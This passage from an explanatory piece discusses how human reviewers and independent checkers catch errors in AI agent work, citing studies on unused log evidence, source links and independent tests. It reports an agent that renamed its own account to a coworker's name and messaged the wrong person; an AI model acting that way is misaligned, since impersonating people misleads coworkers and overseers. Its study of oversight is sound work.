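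A checker with its own evidence has a better chance of catching errors. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The log contained signs of the mistake, and simply comparing the recipient with the instructions would have exposed it.

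Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced contained such evidence, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. They judge that an independent checker reading this unused evidence could have caught many of the failures. They did not run such a checker, so the share of failures it would catch and the number of sound runs it would interrupt are unknown. Detection alone would not have been enough, since in 31% of all the failed runs something flagged a problem but no response removed the error.

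### Making each check cheaper

All the methods so far determine how reviewers divide their time. An organization can also help reviewers find errors faster, for example with links to sources. Suppose again that such links cut the average time to find an error in an unflagged output from five minutes to one. If reviewers have 480 minutes a day and divide them in the best way, the number of escaped errors falls from 9.4 to 7.1. With 2,000 minutes, it falls from 6.9 to 1.7.

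Unlike routing, quicker checks help most with the outputs that reviewers would otherwise skip. The calculation assumes that even very brief checks catch errors, so the real gain over an eight-hour day may be smaller. But the study by Hossain and colleagues offers some experimental support, since people approved fewer unsafe agent requests when the screen showed them more of the facts.

A link helps only if the reviewer follows it and the source is right. If the letter and the linked table contain the same outdated dose, the reviewer will confirm the error. Automatic tests have the same weakness when the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests, since it can misunderstand the task in both. A test that someone wrote from the original requirements before seeing the code is less likely to share the code's mistakes.

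Smaller batches are a common recommendation for code. In 2006, SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, published an analysis of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. Reviewers may have skimmed the larger changes, but those changes may also have contained fewer defects per line, and nobody had assigned the sizes at random. Splitting a change can also make some errors harder to catch. If one part removes a security check and another part is supposed to add its replacement, two reviewers who each see only one part may both approve, even though the replacement is missing.
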